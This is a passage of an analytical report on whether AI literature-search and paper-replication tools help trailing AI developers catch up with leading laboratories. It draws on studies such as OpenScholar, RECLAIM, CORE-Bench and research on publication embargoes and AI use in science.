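The trend in industry publishing is less clear. The share of papers with at least one author from a company has dropped since a peak between 2018 and 2021, though it is still higher than in 2014. Coakley and colleagues take this to mean that companies publish fewer papers, but their chart shows only the share. The total grew from 6,616 papers in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024, so the number from industry would have fallen only if its share had dropped by more than about 45%. The measure also includes every kind of company, so a DeepMind paper counts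 the same as a university paper with one co-author from a retailer.

From 2018 onwards, papers with company authors documented their experiments more thoroughly than purely academic papers in most comparisons. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the industry papers still being published may be essentially academic research, or work that no longer gives the company an edge. They present this as a guess, but it fits an embargo very well. If a company holds back its most valuable papers and releases the rest in full, its published work becomes better documented but less useful to competitors.

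### Whether the most useful part is going

Conference papers have become more open, while developers now disclose less about the most capable models. Both trends can occur at once because different people produce the papers and the models. Universities still write much of the conference literature, but they built only one of the 95 notable models of 2025. A paper can include complete code for an experiment on a small model and still leave out what a developer needs for a large one.

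How much the ten-person team loses when laboratories withhold papers depends on how unevenly useful knowledge is spread across the literature. Suppose ten papers a year contain half of everything that would help the team train a reasoning model, and the other 12,000 contain the other half. If the laboratories withhold five of those ten, the team loses a quarter of the useful material. To make up for it, the team would have to get 50% more out of the other 12,000, which would be hard because those papers cover other subjects. If useful knowledge is spread evenly, losing five papers makes almost no difference.

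Nobody has directly measured how much of what leading laboratories know is still published. That would require a list of the methods used in a leading model and the date each became public, and only the laboratories could supply the list of methods. I think the indirect evidence available points to a real loss of public knowledge in one area, training data. Companies are most secretive about data, and better data can apparently improve a model a great deal. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks, although Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. It attributes this result to pruning the data, removing duplicates and choosing the data well.

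The same example shows why the loss may be only partial. OLMo comes from Ai2, a non-profit institute that releases the training data and code for its models, so a trailing developer can learn how Ai2 selects training data even though it can't read how Google does.

### Who writes down what the leaders leave out

Chinese developers have published much of the kind of detail that other leading laboratories now withhold. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024 gave the number of parameters (671 billion), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time (about 2.8 million processor-hours). OpenAI had left all of these out for GPT-4. DeepSeek's report on R1 a month later also described two approaches that had failed, scoring each step of the model's reasoning and searching through possible solutions as a chess program searches through moves. Laboratories usually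 keep such failures private, and a short account of one can save another team weeks of work.

These reports have gaps too. The R1 report left out details, so the ByteDance group had to look for its own fixes, and DeepSeek, like most companies that release weights, didn't release the model's training data. A trailing developer gets the finished weights, a good outline of the method and some of the numbers. That is much more than it gets from a leading American laboratory, but less than the Transformer paper provided.

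The unicorn preprint found that firms in China consistently published more papers than firms in the United States. *Science* noted that Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies in the study, had just released the weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models at the time. According to Stanford HAI, China contributed 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024. Citations are a crude measure, since researchers also cite popular datasets and surveys, but the rise suggests that not all of the work Chinese groups publish is routine.

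This supply could end. A company that is behind can use open publication to attract engineers, customers and outside improvements, and it has less to lose from telling others how its model works. If it takes the lead, it will have the same incentives to withhold its methods that OpenAI and Google had. A Chinese developer in the lead would also know how valuable its methods are, which Google could hardly have known about the Transformer when it published the idea.

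Academic groups and smaller firms add to what is published by rediscovering what others have withheld. A team sees that a leading model has a new ability, guesses how it works, tries a few versions on a small model and publishes the one that works. This can produce a better paper than the leader would have written, because the team has to show why each part is needed. *DAPO* did this by adding its changes one at a time. Rediscovery works less well when the experiment is too expensive for anyone outside a large company. A university can test a new training rule on a small model, but it can't discover the problems that appear only in a run that costs $100 million.

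Blog posts are the third source. A company may announce a model with a page of test results and two paragraphs on the method, and an engineer elsewhere may describe a week of debugging in detail. Neither post would appear in the unicorn count or in a survey of conference papers, so both counts understate what is public. The amount they miss has probably grown as companies have moved from journals to their own websites.

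| Source | What a trailing developer can learn | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory's model report | Which abilities are possible, test scores | Size, data, training method |
| Chinese developer's technical report | Design, main settings, sometimes failures | Training data, some decisive details |
| Conference paper | Code and tests of one idea | Evidence from very large training runs |
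| Non-profit's open model | Data, code and weights | Methods that only the leaders have found |
| Blog post | Practical fixes, early results | Careful comparisons, review by others |

### A six-month embargo and a four-month lag

How well DeepMind's embargo keeps rivals behind depends on timing. Suppose a laboratory shows a new ability in January, finishes its paper on the method that month, and holds the paper for six months. If a trailing developer matches the ability in May, the paper can't have helped, because it doesn't come out until July.

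Selling a model reveals that a method for building it exists, even if the developer keeps that method secret. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores on several mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI never published o1's training method, but it did say that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more training and more time to think. From those statements and a working product, other developers could tell that the approach was worth the money.

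The clock doesn't always start on launch day, though. A laboratory may finish a paper months before it puts the method in a product. Let r be the month in which it finishes the paper, counting from the launch, so that r is negative if the paper comes first. Let e be the length of the embargo, u the time that another team needs to put the paper to use, and L the lag. The paper can help the team catch up only if

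r + e + u ≤ L.

If a trailing developer is four months behind and needs one month to use a paper, the paper can help only if the laboratory finishes it no later than three months after the launch. A six-month embargo moves that deadline to three months before the launch, so papers finished between those dates come out too late to help. Laboratories probably write most of their papers about a new model during that period.

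If a trailing developer matches an ability in four months, while the paper describing it is still under embargo, it didn't need the paper. The embargo may still have slowed the developer down, because with the paper it might have needed only two months. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar abilities whose papers were published early and late, and the comparison could be biased because laboratories don't choose at random which papers to delay.

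An embargo could easily delay a team by more time than a research-synthesis tool saves. In the earlier example, a tool that tripled a team's reading speed saved it ten days. If one necessary paper is under embargo for six months and the team can't work out the method itself, it waits about 180 days, however fast it reads. If it can work out the method in a month, the embargo delays it by only that month. How much leaders gain from secrecy therefore depends on how hard their methods are to rediscover, which must vary enormously. A one-line change to a limit on updates is far easier to test than a data mixture that took two years of experiments.

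### What secrecy does to the pace

Withholding papers may also slow everybody down, including the leaders. The programming contests that Yin and Wang studied, where open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden ones, are the most direct evidence. They explain the result with a model in which each attempt is one of two kinds. In a radical attempt, which happens with probability 1 − p, somebody designs a completely new solution. In an incremental attempt, with probability p, somebody takes the best solution so far and changes one component. After n attempts, the expected number of records grows roughly as

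p · n/ln n + (1 − p) · ln n.

The first term is much larger than the second when n is large. After 1,000 attempts, n/ln n is about 145 and ln n is about 7. If half of the attempts are incremental, the formula gives about 76 records. If only a tenth are, because most people can't see the best solution, it gives about 21. If nobody can build on the best solution, it gives about 7. The formula describes how the number of records grows and isn't meant to give exact counts, but it shows why access matters so much, since small changes to a good solution succeed far more often than fresh starts.

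It also suggests that partial secrecy slows progress without changing its general shape. As long as some attempts build on the best solution, records still accumulate at a rate of about n/ln n, though with a smaller multiplier. A leading laboratory's own engineers can still see its best model and improve it a piece at a time, but the laboratory loses the help of everyone outside.

Yin and Wang compared the fully open contests with the hidden first days of later ones, and also compared the hidden and open phases of the same contests. Each comparison has a weakness that the other mostly avoids. The earlier, fully open contests may have attracted different people or had easier problems. Within a single contest the people and the problem stay the same, but the open phase begins by revealing two days of hidden work at once, so some of the records that follow may come from combining those accumulated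 ideas. The two comparisons agree, which makes the effect of disclosure more believable, although the estimate of its size could still be wrong.

The comparisons also count records without measuring the size of each improvement. If open phases produce many tiny improvements and hidden phases produce a few big ones, 2.3 times as many records could mean much less than 2.3 times as much progress.

The data include AI research, with 10,439 algorithms for 385 tasks. In AI, as in the other eight areas, records came in bursts separated by long periods without any, and a long wait since the last record usually meant a long wait for the next. But Yin and Wang tested disclosure only in the programming contests, so it is not known whether the 2.3 figure would hold for AI laboratories.

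A trailing AI developer can download a strong model such as Kimi K3, read how its makers trained it, and improve it, whereas a contestant who couldn't see the leading program during the hidden phase of a contest could improve only his own. Thousands of others can also work on the best public model, even though the best model overall is out of reach. How much secrecy holds back the field therefore depends on how far the best public model is behind the best private one. If the gap is a few months, most outside improvements will still be relevant to the frontier, but if it is several years, many will solve problems that the leaders have already solved.

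Knowledge also flows unevenly. When DeepSeek, ByteDance or Ai2 publishes a method, every leading laboratory can read it that day, test it with far more computing power and keep the results to itself. Other trailing developers can read it too, but they lose access to whatever the leaders stop publishing. A laboratory that has stopped publishing may get almost as much from a research-synthesis tool as before, because it can still search everyone else's papers.

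## How much of a working method the tools recover from papers

To use a method from the literature, a team has to find the right papers, summarise them accurately, judge which of their claims hold, and turn the description into code that works at scale. AI systems now find and summarise papers cheaply and fairly well. The best also rerun other people's working code almost without error. They do much worse when the code is missing, and they are poor at judging which results to trust.

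### OpenScholar and its sixteen judges

OpenScholar, a free system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has had one of the more careful tests of a literature tool. Asai, He and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *OpenScholar*, and Ai2 announced in February 2026 that *Nature* had accepted a version (*Now in Nature*, 2026).

Its designers split 45 million open-access papers into blocks of 250 words, which gave about 234 million passages. For each question, the system fetches the 100 passages closest in meaning, then adds papers from a keyword search and a web search. When it ranks the results, it also favours highly cited papers and allows at most three passages from any one paper.

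A language model writes a draft from the top ten passages, then writes up to three comments on it. If a comment points to missing material, the system searches again before revising the draft. Finally, it adds citations to statements that need a source and lack one, where a passage supports them.

In the main test, PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 questions about recent work in computer science, physics and biomedicine, and answered them with citations. They could use ordinary search engines but not language models, and took an average of 56 minutes per answer. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with AI-generated ones, but never for questions they had written themselves. They preferred the answer from a small version of OpenScholar, with 8 billion parameters, in 51% of comparisons and the human answer in 37%, and called the rest ties. When OpenScholar used GPT-4o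 to generate its answers, the experts preferred them to the human ones in 70% of comparisons. They preferred the answers from GPT-4o without search in 32%.

OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, which could have swayed the judges, so Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of OpenScholar's answers to roughly human length. The experts still preferred the shortened versions or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% at full length, so length explains little of the result. Nature Asia (2026) gives similar figures for the published version, along with its caution that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

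The judges rated coverage, organisation, relevance and usefulness. When they explained a preference, they mentioned coverage most often, and some complained that OpenScholar had cited outdated or less representative papers. Nobody tried to build anything from the answers, so an overview of methods for stabilising a training run could score well on all four without including a number that an engineer needs to apply them.

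Searching nearly eliminates invented references. GPT-4o on its own made up 79% of the computer science papers it cited and 95% of the biomedical ones, while the small OpenScholar made up none. Whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it is a harder test. Asai and colleagues score this with

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R),

where R is the share of statements needing a source that have adequate support, and P is the share of citations that are relevant and necessary. On computer science questions the small OpenScholar scored 48 out of 100. The measure is strict, since it counts a sentence as unsupported even when the citation stands in the next sentence. Even so, an engineer would be unwise to copy a setting from an answer without opening the paper it cites.

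A thousand questions cost about $3 with the small version and about $50 with the GPT-4o version. The language models in this test date from 2024. Newer ones probably write better answers, but they still can't cite a paper that the search didn't find.

### Papers that the search misses

When Tay tested Undermind, one of the stronger commercial tools, against published systematic reviews, it found between 30% and 80% of the studies each review included after searching for about eight minutes. Such reviews ask narrow questions in established terms, so they should be among the easier cases. Elicit reported finding 85% with a newer model in February 2026, but that is the company's own figure.

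How much a missed paper matters depends on how many papers the team needs. If any one of ten papers describes the fix, a tool that misses half of them will almost certainly turn up at least one. If the fix requires three particular papers, and the tool finds each with a probability of 80%, it finds all three only 51% of the time. At 30% it would find all three about once in 37 attempts. (Both figures assume that the chances are independent.)

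Some causes of these misses, such as the paywalls Tay mentions, should be less serious in machine learning, where most papers are free. The tools' neglect of small subfields may be just as serious. Neal Haddaway, a specialist in evidence synthesis whom Tay quotes, finds that AI searches on broad questions favour the dominant line of work and miss such subfields. A team whose training run keeps collapsing may need a trick from a rarely cited subfield.

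AstaBench, which Bragg and colleagues ran on 57 agents in 2025, tests computer science literature more directly. The best tools scored about 85% on long questions that required a cited answer, and several commercial products did no better than a simple general-purpose agent. Finding papers remained far from solved. The best agent recovered only about 43% of the reference table when asked to build a table comparing papers.

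The difference between 85% and 43% matters to a trailing developer because someone preparing a training run wants a table listing the model size, data, batch size and learning rate of each earlier attempt. A prose answer can leave out one of these details and still be correct, but in a table the omission leaves an empty cell. These scores are a year old, and current models would probably do better.

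### Which claims to believe

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a long effort to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code, which succeeded with 162. If that failure rate is typical, a tool that reports every paper faithfully will pass on many results that a team using it can't reproduce. OpenScholar favors highly cited papers, but this helps only to the extent that researchers cite reproducible results.

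AI reviewers have a poor record when they judge papers from the text alone. In one of the studies that Salunkhe and colleagues discuss, language models gave machine-written papers an average score of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. In a second study, one model judged 14% of the machine-written papers comparable to the human originals, and another judged 82% comparable. In a third, an automated reviewer accepted ten of 45 machine-written manuscripts. Human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten.

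All three studies used machine-written papers, which may suit machine reviewers especially well. But agents also have trouble judging their own work. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents how confident they were after rerunning published code. The agents succeeded 93% of the time and reported an average confidence of 32%. Underconfidence alone would be easy to correct for, but their ratings distinguished correct runs from incorrect ones no better than guessing, so a team couldn't use them to decide which results to check.

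Language models judge claims better when they have more evidence. Salunkhe and colleagues gave a language model the logs and saved outputs of each replication attempt and let it recompute the numbers. Its verdicts on which attempts had succeeded agreed with those of human graders at an F1 of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. Papers rarely come with such logs and outputs, so part of the difficulty in judging their claims is a lack of published evidence, which a more capable reader would also face.

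### From a description to running code

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) set the pattern for later tests by having AI agents replicate 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference without the original code. The papers' authors helped check the detailed marking schemes. A cheaper variant marks the code without running it. Code that looks right to a grader may still train a bad model, so scores on this variant are weaker evidence of whether a method works. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses this variant and limits agents to an hour because earlier results showed little improvement after that.

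AI agents can now rerun working code almost routinely. Nadgir and colleagues tested agents on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, a set of 39 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, without installation instructions. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, and the next four configurations each solved 38. The software around the model made a large difference, with GPT-5.4 solving 95% of the tasks in one agent program and 51% in another.

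In a small randomised study of 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, working with an agent cut the time people needed to reproduce a result by more than half. The true saving may be larger, because a fifth of the people working alone hit the three-hour limit before they finished.

Unlike CORE-Bench, which includes only papers whose code someone has already shown to run, *RECLAIM* uses papers as their authors left them. Salunkhe and colleagues took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and for each one chose the experiment that needed the least computing but would still establish the main claim. For example, one paper proposes a way of adapting image-recognition models. To reproduce it, an agent must reach 79.42% accuracy, within a stated tolerance, on a set of satellite photographs. The agent gets the paper, any other material its authors released, and up to 96 hours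 on an Nvidia H100 processor.

| What the paper's authors released | Best agent's success rate | Share of NeurIPS 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% | 33% |
| Code and data, no weights | 27% | 44% |
| No code, but public data | 15% | 13% |

The remaining 10% of papers contained no experiments or depended on something outsiders couldn't get. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, reproduced 41%, 27% and 12% in the three groups. Weighted by how common each group is, those rates average about 30% for papers an agent could attempt. That is probably too high for the whole conference, because the benchmark leaves out expensive experiments.

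The rates are uncertain because there were only 33 or 34 papers in each group and one attempt per paper. The 95% Wilson interval is 26% to 58% for the 41% rate and 7% to 31% for the 15% rate. The decline is more believable than the exact figures because all four agents did worst without code. The rise in code sharing at conferences therefore probably helps these tools a good deal.

The four models in *RECLAIM*, three of which had open weights, were also not the strongest available. The CORE-Bench agents used more capable commercial models, so the gap between 41% and 100% reflects differences in the models as well as the tasks. It is still unknown whether a frontier model would reproduce most of the papers without code.

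The failed attempts used an average of 29% of the computing time they were allowed, which suggests there is room for improvement. In the group allowed the most time, 48 attempts used 6% of it and reproduced one claim in total. The most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A careful engineer would reproduce a baseline score first and look for a bug if it came out wrong.

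Partial success was much more common than full success. When the code was public but the weights weren't, the strongest agent got at least a partial result on 67% of papers and the weakest on 27%, while full reproduction ranged from 15% to 27% across the four agents. A partial result may be useful to a trailing developer because an engineer can take over a program that runs and gets close to the reported result. But it may also fall well short, like the ByteDance group's first run, which worked but scored 17 points too low.

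Errors accumulate over a whole project. In AstaBench's end-to-end tasks, agents completed up to about 70% of the individual steps, but no agent completed every step in more than 5% of projects. If each of ten steps had an independent 70% chance of success, all ten would succeed about 3% of the time.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Replication tests give an agent a known result to reproduce. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. One agent was asked how to control the personas of language models, and the other how to detect when the data reaching a model for tables has changed since training. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate credits for processors.

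The agents did all of the engineering. They fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. They were impressed by the literature reviews and found the opening hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

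The agents ran into trouble when experiments failed. The agent working on changes in data tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With 110 hours still left, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called the argument "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

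AI reviewers had pointed out most of the faults that the human experts later raised, but they listed the serious ones among many minor complaints. The agents treated all the complaints alike, adding caveats where they needed to run a new experiment. Both agents also gave too much weight to one lenient reviewing tool's recommendation of an early draft.

Two of the changes in *DAPO* raised the AIME score by only one or two points each. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and a single pass through the test can't reliably detect a gain that small. If a trailing developer's agent tried each change once and dropped any that didn't raise the score, it would probably discard some that belonged in the final recipe.

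The evidence is limited. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, the graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also could not use Anthropic's strongest model for this kind of work. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program ended similarly, although that agent did find real data to test on and used up its model budget in about two days.

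Catching up should also be easier than the task these agents faced. A team trying to match R1 knows the result is possible and has a target score, so it can keep changing the program to raise its own score. Agents are better at this than at deciding what counts as an answer. The rejections are therefore stronger evidence that agents can't do a leader's search for new methods than that they can't help a follower copy an old one.

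### What a good recipe leaves to experiment

Conference papers describe the version of a method that worked, and the nine-page limit at NeurIPS leaves little room for the settings that were abandoned. Papers also omit routine facts such as computing time. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the computing time for the chosen experiment directly from only 20 of their 100 papers and had to estimate it for the rest.

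OpenScholar's own training recipe should be fairly easy to recover, because Asai and colleagues released the code, data and weights as well as the paper. They had Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, write questions based on the abstracts of 10,000 papers and answer them with the full OpenScholar process. The same model compared the first and last drafts of each answer and kept the better one. About 20% of the time it chose the first, because repeated revision had made the text worse. It then graded the answers it had kept and discarded any that scored below 4.5 out of 5 on either organisation or accuracy. Asai and colleagues mixed the rest with other material to make 130,000 examples, and trained the 8-billion-parameter model on them for two epochs, or passes through the data.

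If the ten-person team wanted to use this recipe to train a newer, larger model to answer questions about the team's field, a tool could fill in the first column of the table below in a few minutes.

| What a tool can extract | What the team must still find out | How it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the data is scientific and half general | Whether half is right for the new model | Train on several mixtures |
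| 130,000 examples, two epochs | Whether more data or another epoch helps or hurts | Train for longer and compare |
| Keep answers that score at least 4.5 out of 5 | Whether a different grading model is as strict | Have people check a sample |
| Up to three rounds of self-criticism | Whether the new model benefits from them | Switch them off and compare answers |
| Training settings in the released code | Whether they stay stable in a larger model | Run the larger model |

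The self-criticism step shows why the second column matters. When Asai and colleagues removed the step from the GPT-4o version, the citation score fell from 39.5 to 31.0. Removing it from the small model raised the score slightly, from 47.9 to 50.2, and hardly changed correctness. A tool can accurately report both results from the paper, but the team can't tell from them how removing the step would affect its own model, which differs in size and training.

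The data mixture is harder to settle. Asai and colleagues also tested their system with the original 8-billion-parameter model, without this training, and the system did worse. This shows that the training helped overall, but not how much of the gain came from the half-and-half split, the filter or the extra examples. A team that changes all three at once and gets a bad result won't know which change caused it.

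Stability fixes are often single numbers, such as the limit of 0.28 in *DAPO*. A tool can copy that number, but it was chosen for one 32-billion-parameter model and one kind of problem. A much larger run may develop different faults, some of which appear only after weeks of training. If no group that publishes its work has trained at that size, the literature contains no fix for those faults.

### Gaps that better software could close

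Better tools could recover much of what is already public. A literature tool can search for an hour instead of eight minutes, follow more citations, and read the supplements and code, where authors often put settings missing from the paper. It can also check every cited sentence against its source. An agent can reproduce a baseline before it tries the new method, and keep working while it still has budget. None of this requires a large cluster. One model's score on CORE-Bench rose from 51% to 95% without a change of model, which suggests that better software could help quickly.

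A tool that tracked replications would also assess claims better than one that relies on citation counts. But it would depend on people publishing their replications, and failed ones are harder to publish.

Choosing a data mixture and finding out how a model behaves at scale require computing power. Suppose a team tests five mixtures at three learning rates and trains each combination twice, for 30 runs in all. If each run takes eight processors six hours, they take 1,440 processor-hours together, or $2,880 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume. Thirty runs the size of DeepSeek-V3, at about 2.8 million processor-hours each, would cost around $168 million at the same price. Developers therefore test mixtures on small models and hope the best one will also be best in the large run. A reading tool can suggest which mixtures to test first.

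A better tool can't retrieve failed runs that nobody described in public. With more computing power, the team could repeat those runs, but it would be paying to make the same mistakes. The cheapest way to learn about them is to ask someone who was there when they failed.

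## Who uses the tools and who benefits

No published study appears to have measured whether machine-learning developers who use literature tools catch up sooner than those who don't. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, comes closest. It surveyed fewer than a hundred computing researchers about which AI tools they used for research. Some worked in machine learning, but others were students or security specialists, and knowing which tools they used isn't enough to tell whether anyone trained a better model as a result. All the other evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from other sciences, concerns writing more than reading, and predates current research agents.

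### Academics, English and experience

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of language-model use in 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before the ChatGPT era, compared the words in the two versions, and searched later abstracts for GPT-3.5's typical word choices. They counted an author as a user from the first paper that showed these signs. Compared with similar authors without such signs, users went on to post 36% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

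The gains were larger for people who probably found English harder, which the researchers estimated from names and workplaces. On arXiv, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% more papers, compared with 24% more for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

These figures may overstate the models' effect. An author in a productive year posts more papers, and each extra paper gives the detector another chance to flag AI use, so the apparent start of AI use may partly reflect higher output. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They also excluded the core areas of AI research so that the field's rapid growth would not distort the estimate, but this removed the authors who matter most for the question of catching up.

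*Large Language Models in Academia* (Kwon and Yang, 2025) studied a group closer to AI developers, 4,582 computer science scholars at 194 top American universities. Their publication rates grew by 3.2% in 2023 and 12.8% in 2024. Junior scholars gained more than senior ones, with the gain falling by roughly 1% for each year of experience. But native English speakers gained more than non-native speakers, the opposite of the pattern on arXiv.

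Both results may be right, since non-native speakers with posts at top American universities have usually written papers in English for years and may need little help with it. That would explain their small gain, but not why native speakers gained more. The effect of language is therefore unsettled, at least in computer science, while the advantage for junior researchers has more support.

*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in over two million biomedical papers. Between 2021 and 2024, it rose from 4% to 20% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 6% to 17% in papers from English-speaking ones. With other differences between the papers held constant, the rise was about two percentage points larger in non-English-speaking countries. Use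 also grew faster at lower-ranked institutions, and faster among junior scientists than senior ones, especially when they supervised the paper.

Authors who had already published AI research increased their use by 1.2 percentage points more than other authors, and this difference was larger in non-English-speaking countries. That fits Cohen and Levinthal's point about prior knowledge. A Chinese AI start-up, for example, faces a language barrier and has the technical background to use the tools well.

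### A randomised trial of AI feedback

All of these studies compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, or compare periods before and after it arrived. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a randomized experiment on 31,020 papers posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024. The researchers chose about half the papers at random and emailed their authors a private link to AI-generated comments on the paper. They did not contact the other authors. They then counted the revised versions posted within a month.

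The feedback raised the number of revisions by 12.55%. Few authors revise a preprint in any given month, so the increase was from about 40 revisions per thousand papers to about 45. The effect was concentrated among authors and papers with fewer advantages, as the table shows. The h-index in the third row measures how many well-cited papers a researcher has written.

| Group | Rise in revisions | P-value for the opposite group |
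|---|---|---|
| Authors only in countries where English is not dominant | 19.9% | 0.98 |
| Papers that cite few references | 26.4% | 0.63 |
| Authors with a lower h-index | 20.2% | 0.31 |
| Authors at an earlier career stage | 18.9% | 0.28 |

The P-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this far from zero if the feedback did nothing. By this measure, the experiment found no clear effect in any of the opposite groups. But a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another do not prove that the groups differ. The evidence for a difference is fairly good for language, where the estimate for authors in English-dominant countries was almost exactly zero. It is weaker for experience, because senior authors may also have responded a little.

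Some authors may also have revised their papers only because an email reminded them of the papers. Wang and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole effect, partly because the authors who received feedback used language models slightly more in their own papers over the following year. If they are right, the trial is the best evidence that AI helps most when people lack knowledgeable colleagues to ask. However, the trial tested comments on finished drafts, which an author can respond to in an afternoon, rather than literature searches.

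### Writing more without learning more

Most of the studies count papers because papers are easy to count. Suppose a researcher needs 100 days to produce a paper and spends 30 of them writing. If a language model halves the writing time, she finishes in 85 days and produces about 18% more papers a year, but she hasn't read anything she wouldn't have read anyway. A trailing developer gains nothing from the faster writing unless its team uses the 15 days saved to learn something.

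The extra papers may make reading harder. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. Readers can no longer take polished writing as a sign of careful work, and the researchers worry that reviewers will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. Losing that sign affects newcomers more, because they find it harder than experienced engineers do to judge an unfamiliar paper by its experiments.

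The same study includes one measure of what people read. In February 2023 Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The researchers used records of 246 million arXiv views and downloads to compare visitors from Bing with visitors from Google, before and after the change. Bing's users began to open books 26% more often, and the papers they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations. Two months can matter in this field, since roughly that much time passed between DeepSeek's report on R1 and the ByteDance group's account of how to make the method work.

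The Bing data come closest to showing that AI search helps people find material they would otherwise have missed, but they don't show who the readers were. A student who had never trained a model and an engineer at Google would both count as visitors from Bing, so the data can't show which of them gained more or whether either understood what they opened.

The field as a whole may concentrate on fewer subjects even if every team reads more widely. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, and junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner. The researchers measured the range of subjects by representing each paper as a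 list of 768 numbers and calculating how far apart a sample of papers lay. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range than other papers, and later papers that built on them engaged with one another 22% less.

These results are limited evidence about chatbots or literature tools, because the data go back to 1980, most of the AI methods in them are older data-analysis techniques, and the study leaves out computer science and mathematics. Successful scientists may also have been quicker to adopt AI, although the advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards areas that already have plenty of data. If literature tools had a similar effect in machine learning, trailing teams would learn popular methods faster, most of which the leaders already know, but would be no better at finding unusual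 ones.

Reading a summary may also teach people less than reading the papers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested AI tools on research about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings thunderstorms to north-western Europe. The tools overstated how much researchers agreed, and one repeated a common description that conflicted with the original definition. The study concludes that PhD students whose understanding of the subject was no better than that shown in these summaries could not place their own work within it.

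For the ten-person team, the equivalent would be an engineer who knows from a summary that the upper limit on updates should be 0.28 but not what the limit prevents. This makes no difference as long as the training recipe works, but when a larger model fails in a new way, she is less equipped to diagnose the failure than someone who worked through the original papers. Heavy use of the tools could therefore speed up a team's first attempt and slow its later ones, though nobody has tested this with developers.

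### Small firms and poorer countries

Almost nothing is known about small firms, because the large studies draw on academic papers and small firms write few of them. Prices suggest that small firms can afford the tools. In July 2026, The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported average costs per task, in a set of standard tests, of $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable, $0.95 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and $0.04 for DeepSeek's best model. At those rates, a thousand tasks would cost $2,750 with Fable and $40 with DeepSeek's model. Literature searches may use more or less computing than those tests, but either amount would be a very small expense for a firm that rents processors to train models.

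The same prices are harder to afford for a researcher in a poor country, who may also lack a reliable internet connection. According to *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. By the second half of 2025, adoption was growing twice as fast in the richer countries of the global North as in the South. Countries whose languages are common in training data had adopted generative AI at about twice the rate of others. In the physical sciences and engineering, *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found high adoption per head across most of the world, but not in Sub-Saharan Africa.

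Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, expect free or cheap tools to give less well-equipped institutions some abilities that only elite laboratories used to have. They add that many researchers lack reliable electricity or internet access, that most systems work best in English, and that commercial providers host many of the models. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) doubts that a lack of access to AI is what holds poorer institutions back. It cites an analysis of more than 230,000 articles in which authors from the global South took up AI writing tools more eagerly than Western authors, but Western authors still received more citations.

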